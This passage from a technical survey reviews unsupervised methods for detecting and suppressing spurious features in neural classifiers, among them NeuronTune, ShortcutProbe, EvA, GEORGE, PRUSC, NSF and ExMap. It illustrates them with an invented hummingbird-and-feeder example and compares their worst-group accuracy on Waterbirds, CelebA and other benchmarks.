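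Incorrect labels cause a related problem. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) notes that when labels are noisy or images are corrupted, the misclassified samples may not belong to minority groups. If someone had labelled photographs of hummingbirds as "bee", a network that correctly recognised the birds would appear wrong. Those apparent errors would have high plumage activations, and enough of them would cause NeuronTune to flag the plumage neuron.

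### Retraining without the flagged neurons

After finding the flagged set $S$, Zheng and colleagues freeze the feature extractor and fit a new last layer:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell\big(W\tilde\phi(x)+b,\ y\big)\big], \qquad \tilde\phi_j(x)=\begin{cases}0 & j\in S\\ \phi_j(x) & j \notin S.\end{cases}$$

The retraining uses the original training data, in batches with equal numbers of examples from each class. The method repeats the detection and retraining several times, then selects a version without group labels by taking the one with the largest sum of absolute scores over all neurons and classes.

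For the image of the bee at the feeder, setting the feeder neuron to zero lowers the "hummingbird" logit from 3.12 to 0.12, while SpuFix leaves it at 0.57. Unlike SpuFix, NeuronTune removes the neuron's whole contribution for every class and every image.

Zheng and colleagues also give a proof that retraining brings the network closer to an unbiased one. In the example with $p = 0.95$, the weight on the spurious part stays at 0.9, while the weight on the core part rises from 0.1 to about 0.9. This rise follows from assuming that every neuron responds about equally to the two parts. But the last layer only adds up neurons, so the same assumption implies that the original network also had roughly equal weights, which contradicts its starting weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the method works than the proof is.

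### How much of the gain comes from the flagged neurons

The table gives worst-group accuracy for standard training, NeuronTune and two variants. One variant chooses which neurons to suppress using the training data instead of held-out data, and the other retrains the last layer with equal class sizes but suppresses no neurons.

| Dataset | Standard training | Neurons found on training data | No neurons suppressed | NeuronTune |
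|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 58.5% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 42.0% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 80.0% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

NeuronTune improves on standard training on all four datasets, though average accuracy drops by 1.3 to 3.6 points. The share of the improvement that comes from suppressing the flagged neurons varies widely, so comparing only standard training with the final result would credit the detection step with far too much. Suppression accounts for 29.2 of the 35.9 points gained on CelebA, but only about half of the 19.6 points gained on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, it accounts for less than one point of a 25-point improvement, because retraining without suppression already reaches 81.5 per cent.

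Finding the neurons on training data works much worse, and on MultiNLI the result is 26 points below standard training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorised patterns in that data. This would fit the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose networks made almost no errors on their training images. The training set contains counterexamples, but a network that has memorised them makes too few errors for the medians to be informative.

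In another test on CelebA, the researchers used half of the validation set to find the neurons and the other half to retrain the last layer. They multiplied the flagged activations by a factor between 0 and 1. Worst-group accuracy was 87.3 per cent with a factor of 0, 71.5 per cent with 0.2, and 73.0 per cent with 1, which leaves the activations unchanged. A new last layer can undo a factor of 0.2 by making the neuron's weight five times larger, so only a factor of 0 prevents it from using the neuron.

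### Core neurons with a high score

A neuron can also have a high score because it responds to a core feature of the class that the network wrongly predicts. Suppose the blurred wings of some held-out bees look like a hummingbird's and raise the plumage neuron's activation from 0.1 to 1.0. If these bees make up most of the misclassified ones, the neuron's score for "bee" is 0.9. NeuronTune then sets the neuron to zero for every class, including hummingbirds, which the neuron correctly identifies.

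This probably happens to some extent in any network. A network misclassifies an image when the evidence for the wrong class outweighs the evidence for the right one, so neurons that favour the wrong class tend to be more active among the errors, whether they are core or spurious. With the threshold at zero, even a small difference is enough to flag a neuron.

Zheng and colleagues justify combining the lists by arguing that, in a well-defined task, a neuron biased for one class can't be a core contributor to another. They give the example of a "blue" neuron in a task with the classes "rectangle" and "blue colour", which is poorly defined because a blue rectangle could belong to either class. ImageNet doesn't fit this argument well, because Moayeri and colleagues found that most of the spurious features in Salient ImageNet are core for some other class. The main tests of NeuronTune had two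 or three classes, and the largest had nine. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the combined list could include a large share of the layer's neurons.

### ShortcutProbe

In *ShortcutProbe*, the same three researchers (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) look for directions instead of single neurons. They start with images of different classes to which the network gives the same prediction. If the network labels both a hummingbird and a bee "hummingbird", a feature the two representations share may have caused the prediction, and that feature can't be a defining feature of both classes.

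ShortcutProbe learns a matrix $A$ with one row per neuron and $K$ columns, where $K$ is between 2 and 8. The columns, called base vectors, span a small subspace of the representation. The method then projects each representation onto this subspace:

$$s(x) = P_A\,\phi(x), \qquad P_A = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

The projection $s(x)$ is the closest point to $\phi(x)$ within the subspace. For each class $y$, the method collects held-out images that the network correctly labels $y$ and images of other classes that it wrongly labels $y$. It trains $A$ on both sets with two losses:

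$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(h(P_A\phi(x)),\, y\big)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert P_A\phi(x) - \phi(x)\rVert_2^2\big].$$

Here $h$ is the network's original last layer, which stays fixed, and $y$ is the class the network predicted. The first loss is low if the projection alone still leads to that prediction, and the second is low if the projection stays close to the original representation. The method minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, where $\eta$ is the weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$.

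The hummingbird at a feeder has a plumage activation of 2.0 and a feeder activation of 3.0, and the bee at a feeder has 0.1 and 3.0. If the subspace is the feeder direction, both images keep a contribution of 3.0 to the "hummingbird" logit, and the squared distances to the original representations are 4 for the hummingbird and 0.01 for the bee. If the subspace is the plumage direction, the bee keeps a contribution of only 0.12, and both squared distances are 9. Both losses are therefore lower for the feeder direction.

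However, neither loss penalises core features. Hummingbirds without a feeder would pull the learned direction towards plumage, and with a second base vector the subspace could contain both features, which would reduce the second loss to zero. This is probably one reason $K$ has to be small. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the best $K$ that Zheng and colleagues tried was 6. They point out that this matches the dataset's six spurious attributes, which are combinations of race and gender, but one match is weak evidence that the best $K$ generally equals the number of spurious attributes.

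For retraining, the network again keeps its feature extractor and receives a new last layer, which minimises

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}$ is the ordinary loss on equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified images from each class. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}$ is the loss on the projections of those images. The ratio becomes small when the new layer classifies complete representations well but can't recover the class from their projections. The factor $\lambda$ rescales the ratio without moving its minimum, so it acts mostly as a step size.

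The researchers sort each class's held-out images by loss and treat the upper half as errors, rather than dividing them strictly by whether the network was right, so the set of errors is never empty. From each half they keep the images on which the network is most confident. In the high-loss half, this should favour confident mistakes. But if the network makes very few mistakes, most of this half consists of correct predictions, and what those images share with another class may have little to do with a shortcut.

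The table compares the worst-group accuracy of standard training, ShortcutProbe, and deep feature reweighting (Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining the last layer). Both correction methods used the same half of the validation set, and deep feature reweighting used class labels instead of the group labels it normally needs.

| Dataset | Standard training | Deep feature reweighting, class labels only | ShortcutProbe |
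|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

CelebA gives the clearest evidence that detection helps, as it did for NeuronTune. On Waterbirds, the advantage over ordinary retraining is half a percentage point, less than the variation between runs. The gains also depend on the network. With the larger ResNet-152, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 17.4 to only 34.7 per cent.

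On CheXpert, Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned projection with a random one and still did better than when they left out $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}$, so part of the benefit may come from the form of the objective, regardless of the subspace it uses. When they built the projection from Waterbirds training data instead of held-out data, the method barely improved on standard training, because the network classified most of the training images correctly.

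### EvA

EvA, the method in *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025), uses activations to score each neuron separately for each class. It does not use the network's errors. One version of the score needs extra data in which the spurious correlation is weaker or absent, and another uses only the training set.

With extra data, the score is called consistency. It measures how much the distribution of a neuron's activation over images of class $k$ differs between the two sets:

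$$C_{kj} = -d\big(\phi_j \text{ on training images of } k,\ \phi_j \text{ on extra images of } k\big).$$

The distance $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average amount values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If 15 per cent of the training hummingbirds have a feeder activation of 3.0 and the extra hummingbirds have none, the distance is $0.15 \times 3.0 = 0.45$. If the birds themselves look the same in both sets, the distance for plumage is 0. EvA therefore gives the feeder neuron the lower consistency and erases it first.

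Without extra data, EvA uses a score called evidence energy. He and colleagues start from the network's energy, $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which is low when the network is confident. They then approximate how much neuron $j$ lowers the energy through class $k$:

$$e_{kj}(x) = -\,p_k(x)\,w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. They average this over the training images of the class and erase the neurons with the lowest values.

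The formula multiplies the neuron's contribution to the logit by the class probability and reverses the sign. When the network is confident, the formula ranks neurons in almost the same order as Singla and Feizi's importance score. They used that score to choose neurons for people to inspect, whereas EvA treats the top-ranked neurons as spurious.

He et al. justify this by arguing that networks prefer simple features and that spurious features are often simple, so the neurons that add most to confidence are likely to be spurious. They prove only that if the spurious part of the data is less noisy than the core part, a neuron that relies more on the spurious part has the lower energy with a probability above one half, but not necessarily far above.

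With this score, EvA would wrongly erase the hummingbirds' plumage first, because the average contribution is 2.4 for plumage and 0.45 for the feeder. If 95 per cent of the training images had a feeder, the feeder's average contribution would be 2.85 and EvA would erase it first. The score suits datasets like Waterbirds, where nearly the whole class has the spurious cue, but works poorly for the rare cues that neural PCA finds.

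He and colleagues tested both versions with a ResNet-18. One of their datasets, BAR, has photographs of six human actions, such as climbing and fishing, with different backgrounds in the training and test images.

| Method | Extra data for retraining | BAR, accuracy | CelebA, average over groups | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 60.5% | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| EvA, evidence energy | no | 73.7% | 90.5% | 81.3% |
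| Deep feature reweighting | yes | 83.2% | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| EvA, consistency | yes | 89.4% | 91.3% | 86.7% |

The researchers sampled the extra data for CelebA and Waterbirds by group from validation images, so the consistency version isn't unsupervised on those datasets. For BAR, they used half of the test images. The gains were also smaller in a more realistic setting. On nine broad ImageNet classes, evidence energy raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 87.9 to 88.7 per cent.

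Two further results suggest how to interpret the erased neurons. On BAR, He and colleagues replaced evidence energy with each neuron's average activation, ignoring the last-layer weights. Accuracy was still 71.8 per cent, so this cruder measure works nearly as well as evidence energy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy kept rising until they had erased about half of the neurons for each class, then fell steeply. Half of the layer is unlikely to respond to the background alone, so many of the erased neurons were probably mixed or redundant.

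He et al. also found that the lists for different classes on BAR shared few neurons, and that erasing a separate list for each class gave better accuracy than erasing a single list for all classes. This supports using separate lists instead of NeuronTune's combined list when there are more than two classes.

### The need for counterexamples

In the hummingbird example, suppose we remove the bees at feeders from the held-out data. If these were the only bees the network got wrong, the set of misclassified bees is now empty and the score is undefined. If other errors remain, their median feeder activation is about 0.1, the same as for correctly classified bees. NeuronTune flags nothing in either case, although the network would still label a bee at a feeder "hummingbird".

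More errors don't help unless they involve the feeder. Because the score uses medians, the feeder has to be present in more than half of the misclassified bee images. If the feeder causes four errors out of ten and blur causes the other six, the median is again 0.1. A class with several spurious features, each responsible for a minority of its errors, could score zero on all of them.

The counterexamples must also have a class label. A photograph of a feeder with nothing on it belongs to none of ImageNet's classes, so it can't appear among the misclassified images of any class. Error-based methods can therefore find the feeder only if it also appears with another ImageNet object, such as a bee. Neuhaus and colleagues described two kinds of harm, spurious shared features and spurious class extension. Error-based methods are suited to shared features, like the water jets of fireboats and fountains,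 but they miss a class extension that affects only images outside the known classes.

ShortcutProbe needs counterexamples for the same reason, since it compares images of different classes to which the model gives the same prediction. Sorting by loss ensures that it has images to compare, but not that those images contain a spurious feature. EvA's consistency score needs extra data in which the feature is more or less common than in the training data.

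Evidence energy only partly avoids the requirement. EvA can rank the neurons using training data alone, but someone still has to choose how many to erase, and He and colleagues choose by testing several proportions on validation data. Their experiment with coloured digits shows how much can depend on that data. Every 0 in the training set was red and every 1 was green, so colour and shape predicted the label equally well. In the validation and test sets, the colours were mixed.

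When the validation labels followed the digit, EvA produced a classifier with 97.3 per cent accuracy on digits and 51.5 per cent on colours. When they followed the colour, the classifier had 98.7 per cent accuracy on colours and 52.3 per cent on digits. The training images were the same both times. The activations weren't enough to identify the spurious feature, which depended on the validation labels.

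The number of counterexamples can be small. With only 16 unbiased images for choosing the proportion, the evidence energy version reached 92.9 per cent on this task, compared with 57.1 per cent for direct training. On Waterbirds, He and colleagues also tried choosing the proportion by average accuracy on biased data, without group labels. Worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50 was 85.8 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent when they chose the proportion by worst-group accuracy on unbiased data. A little information about the intended feature may be enough, but the available data contain no such information when the correlation is perfect throughout.

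The benchmarks contain more counterexamples to the spurious correlation than an ordinary held-out sample would. In the Waterbirds validation set that NeuronTune used, half of the landbirds have water behind them, compared with 5 per cent in training.

### What the methods output

The three unsupervised methods produce sets of coordinates or directions, without a description of the feature each set represents. Neuhaus and colleagues' procedure ends with a result such as "graffiti, for the class freight car", which someone can check against new photographs.

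| Method | Evidence it uses | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NeuronTune | activations on misclassified and correct images | one list of neurons for all classes |
| ShortcutProbe | images of different classes with the same prediction | a subspace with 2 to 8 dimensions |
| EvA | change between datasets, or contribution to confidence | a list of neurons for each class |

This is enough for retraining, but the researchers went back to the images to find out what the network had relied on. On CelebA, Zheng et al. found that the images of non-blond people that most activated NeuronTune's top neurons all showed women. He et al. used heatmaps on a photograph of a climber and found that one erased neuron responded to the background and one retained neuron to the body. In both cases, people named the features after looking at a few selected neurons, so we don't know what the other neurons on the list respond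 to.

ShortcutProbe gave the result that was easiest to interpret. With two base vectors, the Waterbirds images most similar to one had land backgrounds and those most similar to the other had water backgrounds. On CelebA, the two vectors matched men and women. But the losses depend only on the subspace the vectors span, so the method could equally have returned two vectors that each mix land and water. For example, the sum and difference of the "land" and "water" vectors span the same subspace and leave every projection unchanged.

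## Do samples that share a spurious feature group together in the representation?

The error-based methods and EvA sort neurons or directions, while another approach sorts the images themselves. If hummingbirds at feeders form a cluster apart from other hummingbirds in the representation, a clustering algorithm can separate them with no information about feeders. Cluster membership then serves as an estimated group label, which group DRO or deep feature reweighting can use in place of a true one.

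### Why a class can split by background

In the invented example, the hummingbird at a feeder has a plumage activation of 2.0 and a feeder activation of 3.0. The hummingbird without a feeder has activations of 2.0 and 0, and the bee at a feeder has 0.1 and 3.0. The two hummingbirds are 3.0 apart, but the hummingbird at the feeder is only 1.9 from the bee. An algorithm that groups nearby points would therefore be more likely to group these images by feeder than by bird. Standard training does little to prevent this, because the last layer can classify the images correctly as long as each class falls on the right side of its boundaries.

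Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, argue that a gap in accuracy implies some separation. The network's prediction depends only on the representation, so if waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had identically distributed representations, the network would misclassify both equally often. For any two subgroups $A$ and $B$ of a class,

$$|\text{Acc}(A) - \text{Acc}(B)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_B),$$

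where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the distributions of their representations and $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any region. A gap of 35 percentage points therefore requires a distance of at least 0.35.

The inequality does not guarantee separate groups, because two distributions can differ that much and still overlap in one continuous cloud. It also covers only the images on which the gap occurs. Several methods cluster training images, but the inequality guarantees no separation among those the network has memorised. Whether the groups separate in practice has to be tested experimentally.

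### Clusters as group labels

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, trains a network in the standard way and takes the penultimate activations of the training images. It compresses them to a few dimensions with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together, and clusters each class separately. It then trains a new network using group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 40.3 to 53.7 per cent on CelebA, but remained below the roughly 90 per cent that group DRO reached on both datasets with the true group labels.

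The makeup of the clusters may explain this result. For waterbirds on land, the best-matching cluster contained at least 91 per cent of the group, but the group might make up only 19 per cent of the cluster. The training set has 56 such images, so about 51 of them would be in a cluster of roughly 270. For blond men, the corresponding figures were 88 and 14 per cent. Group DRO was therefore applied to clusters that consisted mostly of majority images.

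Even such impure clusters can help a developer without group labels detect a problem. On Waterbirds, the standard network's average accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but its accuracy on the worst cluster was 76.8 per cent. This gap understates the problem, since the true worst-group accuracy was 63.3 per cent.

Sohoni and colleagues also clustered representations from BiT, an image network pretrained on a much larger collection. On CelebA, blond men now made up 93 per cent of the best-matching cluster, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3 per cent. On the other datasets, the classifier's own representation worked better. BiT's clusters are also weaker evidence about the classifier, because they show only that BiT represents blond men and blond women differently, not that the classifier uses the difference.

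### Breaking up the clusters

PRUSC, the method in *Out of Spuriousity*, pools the training images from all classes, clusters them, and then changes the network so that the images no longer form those clusters. It uses k-means, which places $k$ centres, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps.

With eight clusters on CelebA, 97.3 per cent of the images had the same gender as the majority of their cluster. Clusters that separated only blond from dark hair would reach about 58 per cent, so the network's representation separates men from women within a hair colour. But blond men are less than 1 per cent of the images, so the figure could be just as high even if all of them were in clusters made up mostly of women.

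PRUSC next builds a small training set. A cluster is dominant for a class if at least 90 per cent of its images belong to that class. Images in a cluster dominated by another class are hard cases, such as a bee image in a cluster of hummingbirds at feeders. PRUSC takes all the hard cases, then fills up each class with equal numbers of its images from its own dominant clusters and from mixed clusters. The set is usually about a tenth the size of the training data.

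It then freezes the network's weights and learns which of them to delete. One part of the loss keeps the classification accurate, another favours deleting weights, and a third, the contrastive loss, rearranges the representation. For an image with representation $z$, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{z^\top z_i^+/\tau}}{\sum_{p} e^{z^\top z_p^+/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{z^\top z_n^-/\tau}}.$$

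The $z^+$ are images of the same class from other clusters, the $z^-$ are images from the same cluster whatever their class, and $\tau$ is a constant. For example, the loss pulls an image of a hummingbird at a feeder towards images of hummingbirds elsewhere and pushes it away from all other images with feeders. After deleting about half of the weights, PRUSC trains the remaining network briefly on the small set.

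Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7 to 89.7 per cent on CelebA and from 74.9 to 82.5 per cent on Waterbirds. With a smaller network on CelebA, the complete method reached 89.6 per cent. Training the whole network on the small set without deleting weights gave 78.9 per cent, and deleting weights without the contrastive loss gave 41.8 per cent. Replacing the clusters with true gender labels in the contrastive loss gave 84.8 per cent. The clusters evidently help, but not only as a substitute for gender labels.

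The groups may capture several attributes at once. On CelebA, the standard network's accuracy was 42.3 per cent for the rarest combination of hair colour and beard. PRUSC raised this to 92.1 per cent, compared with 86.0 per cent for group DRO trained with gender labels. Beards and gender are closely related, so the two cues in this test are not independent.

The ISIC collection of skin photographs is a harder test. Nearly half of its benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant case does. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant test images. PRUSC raised accuracy on this group from 34.4 to 75.1 per cent, although its training data included no malignant cases with patches.

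NeuronTune would have had few errors to use here, because an ordinary held-out sample contains no malignant lesions with patches for the network to misclassify. Clustering does not need errors, only some variation within a class, such as benign lesions with and without patches. PRUSC, for example, started from networks with a training accuracy of about 99 per cent.

### Distance from the class average

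In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues propose a method called Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF). It computes the average representation of each class and checks which average an image is closest to, without using a clustering algorithm. An image closer to another class's average than to its own probably lacks its class's usual spurious feature.

They prove this for a simplified model. The core feature is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the spurious feature is $B$ or $-B$ and agrees with the class with probability $\rho$. The class averages are then 1 and −1 on the core feature and $(2\rho-1)B$ and $-(2\rho-1)B$ on the spurious one. Subtracting the squared distance to the other class's average from the squared distance to an image's own gives

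$$d = -4\big[1 + s\,(2\rho-1)B^2\big],$$

where $s$ is 1 if the spurious feature agrees with the class and −1 if it doesn't. For images that follow the correlation, $d$ is always negative. For counterexamples, it is positive only if $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. At a correlation of 95 per cent, $B$ has to exceed about 1.05. At 75 per cent, it has to exceed 1.41.

In the hummingbird example, NSF can miss the feeder cue when it is rare. If 15 per cent of hummingbirds and 5 per cent of bees are at feeders, the average feeder activation is 0.45 for hummingbirds and 0.15 for bees. A bee at a feeder then has a squared distance of 8.1 from the bees' average and 10.1 from the hummingbirds', so NSF treats it as an ordinary bee. If 95 per cent of hummingbirds were at feeders, its squared distance from their average would be 3.6, and NSF would pick it out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not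 suit weaker biases.

Once NSF has divided a class into images near its own average and images near another, it averages each part and takes the midpoint. In the simplified model, the two parts have spurious values of $B$ and $-B$, so the midpoint is zero, as it would be in unbiased data. NSF then learns a scale $w_j$ and a shift $b_j$ for each neuron,

$$t_j(x) = w_j\big(\phi_j(x) - b_j\big) + b_j ,$$

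that bring the images of every class as close as possible to its midpoint. Neurons that vary within a class but not between midpoints should receive a scale near zero. Finally, NSF trains a new last layer on equal draws from the two parts.

On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 91.1 per cent. When Li and colleagues divided the images at random instead, accuracy reached only 74.0 per cent. Worst-group accuracy also rose on two text datasets, from 68.1 to 73.1 per cent on MultiNLI and from 57.1 to 79.5 per cent on CivilComments, and on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, from 31.2 to 70.2 per cent.

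A low scale could help flag suspicious neurons, but it only indicates that a neuron is dispensable, not that it is spurious. When Li and colleagues discarded the neurons with the lowest scales, accuracy held up better than when they discarded the same number at random. But in their derivation, the scale is also zero for pure noise.

### Sorting by correctness

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the partition into the classifier. Its neural classification tree starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each class splits into an easy branch for the images that the network classified correctly and a hard branch for the rest. The network then trains again with these branches as its labels, and the process can repeat. The network assigns a new image to the branch with the highest output and predicts that branch's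 class, so each prediction also includes a group assignment.

The signal is the network's errors, as in NeuronTune, rather than distance in the representation. If the network follows the spurious attribute in all but a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, counterexamples make up

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

of the errors. With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this is 72 per cent. The method fails to isolate the minority if its features are themselves easy to learn, as Garg and colleagues point out.

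After one split on Waterbirds, 82.2 per cent of the landbirds on water went to the hard landbird branch, while 92.3 per cent of the landbirds on land stayed in the easy branch. On CelebA, 73.3 per cent of the blond men went to the hard branch for blond hair. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.1 per cent on CelebA, although average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.7 to 88.4 per cent.

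Even at those capture rates, minority images may make up less than half of the hard branches. The Waterbirds training set has 184 landbirds on water and 3,498 on land. At the reported rates, the hard branch would receive about 151 of the landbirds on water and up to 269 of those on land, so landbirds on water might make up as little as 36 per cent of it. For blond men, the share could be as low as 15 per cent. These figures are close to those for GEORGE's clusters, so the tree's higher accuracy probably comes more from how it trains than from a purer partition.

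People can still learn something from the branches. Garg and colleagues made GradCAM heatmaps for five randomly chosen images from each branch. For waterbirds, the heatmaps highlighted the water in the easy branch and the bird in the hard one. For blond hair, they highlighted the lower face in the easy branch and the hair in the hard one. For benign images in ISIC, they highlighted the coloured marker in the easy branch and the lesion in the hard one.

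### Representations or explanations

A representation also contains features that the last layer ignores. If a neuron responds strongly to flying birds but has a weight of zero for every class, the bird images could form clear flying and non-flying clusters even though the difference doesn't affect any prediction. Clustering explanations of the predictions, instead of the representations, avoids this because the neuron's contribution is always zero.

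SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) clusters heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network and divides it at each layer according to the neurons' contributions, until every pixel has a share. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe related methods that look for unusual relevance scores in the input or in an inner layer. They note that relevance is specific to a class, so it can distinguish a feature that is an artefact for one class from the same feature when it is valid for another.

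Pixel heatmaps also vary in irrelevant ways. A feeder on the left gives a different heatmap from one on the right, whereas average pooling makes the representation largely insensitive to position. Computing relevance in the penultimate layer would avoid both problems. For a single logit, this relevance is essentially the vector of contributions, which neural PCA also analyses to find subpopulations.

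*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) uses the SpRAy idea to estimate group labels. It computes a heatmap for each validation image, shrinks the heatmaps and clusters them all together. Each combination of cluster and class becomes a group for deep feature reweighting.

Most of the difference between ExMap's 92.5 per cent on Waterbirds and GEORGE's 76.2 per cent comes from the retraining. Chakraborty and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also combining GEORGE's clustering of representations with deep feature reweighting. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

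| Dataset | Representations clustered | Heatmaps clustered | True group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, second object | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

Clustering heatmaps has a small but consistent advantage over clustering representations, and the advantage is much larger when there are two spurious features at once. In UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. On images where neither matched, the standard network's accuracy was 69.0 points below its average. This gap was 63.4 points after clustering representations, 30.7 after clustering heatmaps and 14.2 with true labels for both features.

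This is the best evidence that explanations separate groups better, but it is indirect because the researchers mainly compared accuracy after retraining, not how well the clusters matched the true groups. The evidence also comes from the team that developed ExMap.

### The effect of the validation set

The choice of images to sort matters too. This table gives worst-group accuracy from the main experiments. Garg and colleagues took their baselines from Sohoni and colleagues.

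| Method | Images sorted | Waterbirds, before and after | CelebA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | training | 63.3% → 76.2% | 40.3% → 53.7% |
| PRUSC | training | 74.9% → 82.5% | 49.7% → 89.7% |
| Neural classification tree | training | 63.3% → 88.0% | 40.3% → 86.1% |
| NSF | validation | 72.6% → 91.1% | 47.2% → 84.3% |
| ExMap | validation | 76.8% → 92.5% | 41.1% → 84.4% |

The two methods that use validation images do best on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, while CelebA's groups have about the same proportions in every split.

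*Out of Spuriousity* cites a result that shows how much the balance helps. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of each class from the Waterbirds validation set, without clustering, gives a worst-group accuracy of 92.6 per cent. ExMap's result on Waterbirds is therefore little evidence that its clusters are good. CelebA is more informative, because in Zheng and colleagues' experiments on it, retraining with class labels alone fell well short of ExMap's result.

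### How many clusters

A clustering algorithm can miss a spurious feature that few images contain. Suppose images of hummingbirds differ in two independent ways: half show the bird flying, which changes one activation from 0 to 2, and some show a feeder, which changes another from 0 to 3. With two clusters, k-means favours the split that removes more variance. Splitting by flight removes 1.0. Splitting by feeder removes 1.15 if 15 per cent of the images have a feeder, but only 0.81 if 10 per cent do, in which case k-means would split the images by flight and need more clusters to separate those with a feeder.

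Sohoni and colleagues saw this in practice, as k-means often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. GEORGE therefore searches for the number of clusters with the silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other one. It then divides the clusters further and keeps only those new ones that pass a similar test. Too many clusters would also cause trouble, because accuracy on a tiny cluster can be low by chance.

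ExMap chooses the number of clusters from a graph that links similar heatmaps. It looks for the largest gap among the ten smallest eigenvalues of a matrix describing the graph, since a graph with $k$ nearly separate parts has $k$ eigenvalues near zero. PRUSC always uses eight clusters. On CelebA, using fewer than eight gave low and unstable worst-group accuracy, while using more made little difference.

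NSF needs no such number because it divides each class into at most two parts, but this also means it can't separate two spurious features. Garg and colleagues let the tree grow only while the lowest validation accuracy among its early branches stays close to the best value so far. None of these rules requires human input, although choosing models without group labels raises wider problems.

### From a cluster to a spurious feature

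Silhouette scores and eigenvalues don't distinguish spurious features, such as a background, from legitimate ones, such as a breed or a pose. Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on handwritten digits, with the classes "below 5" and "5 or above", after removing 95 per cent of the 8s. GEORGE found a cluster that held most of the remaining 8s. In 60 per cent of the runs, it also split the 7s into two styles of handwriting. The 8s and both styles of 7 are legitimate members of the "5 or above" class, so these clusters don't indicate a spurious feature.

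Low accuracy on a cluster doesn't show that its samples share a spurious feature. On ISIC, GEORGE separated benign lesions with patches from those without. In 70 per cent of the runs, it also found a cluster of patch-free lesions of which at least 77 per cent had required a biopsy, compared with less than 7 per cent in every other cluster. The standard network did worse on lesions that needed a biopsy, with an AUC of 0.875 against 0.957 overall.

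These lesions are probably just hard to diagnose, as they were for the clinicians who ordered the biopsies. Group DRO with the true labels for this group also reached 0.875. If the network had done poorly on the group only because it was small, giving it more weight should have helped. Knowing about the cluster could keep a hospital from overestimating the model's sensitivity, but the cluster doesn't correspond to a feature that anyone should remove.

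The patches and the biopsies both produced clusters in the same representation, and Sohoni and colleagues could tell them apart because the ISIC dataset records both. In the approach of Pahde and colleagues, model developers and medical experts examine the unusual samples and features before anyone corrects the model.

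## Are single neurons the right thing to inspect?

Singla and Feizi showed people one neuron at a time, and NeuronTune and EvA silence neurons individually. Both approaches work best when a bird and its background activate different neurons, but Zheng and colleagues warned that each neuron may respond to a mixture of core and spurious features, which researchers call entangled. Silencing a mixed neuron removes part of both features, so several later methods look for directions in the representation instead.

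### An example with two neurons

Suppose a network for the Waterbirds task has only two neurons. Neuron 1 adds 1 for a waterbird and 1 for a water background. Neuron 2 adds 1 for a waterbird and 1 for a land background.

| Invented image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
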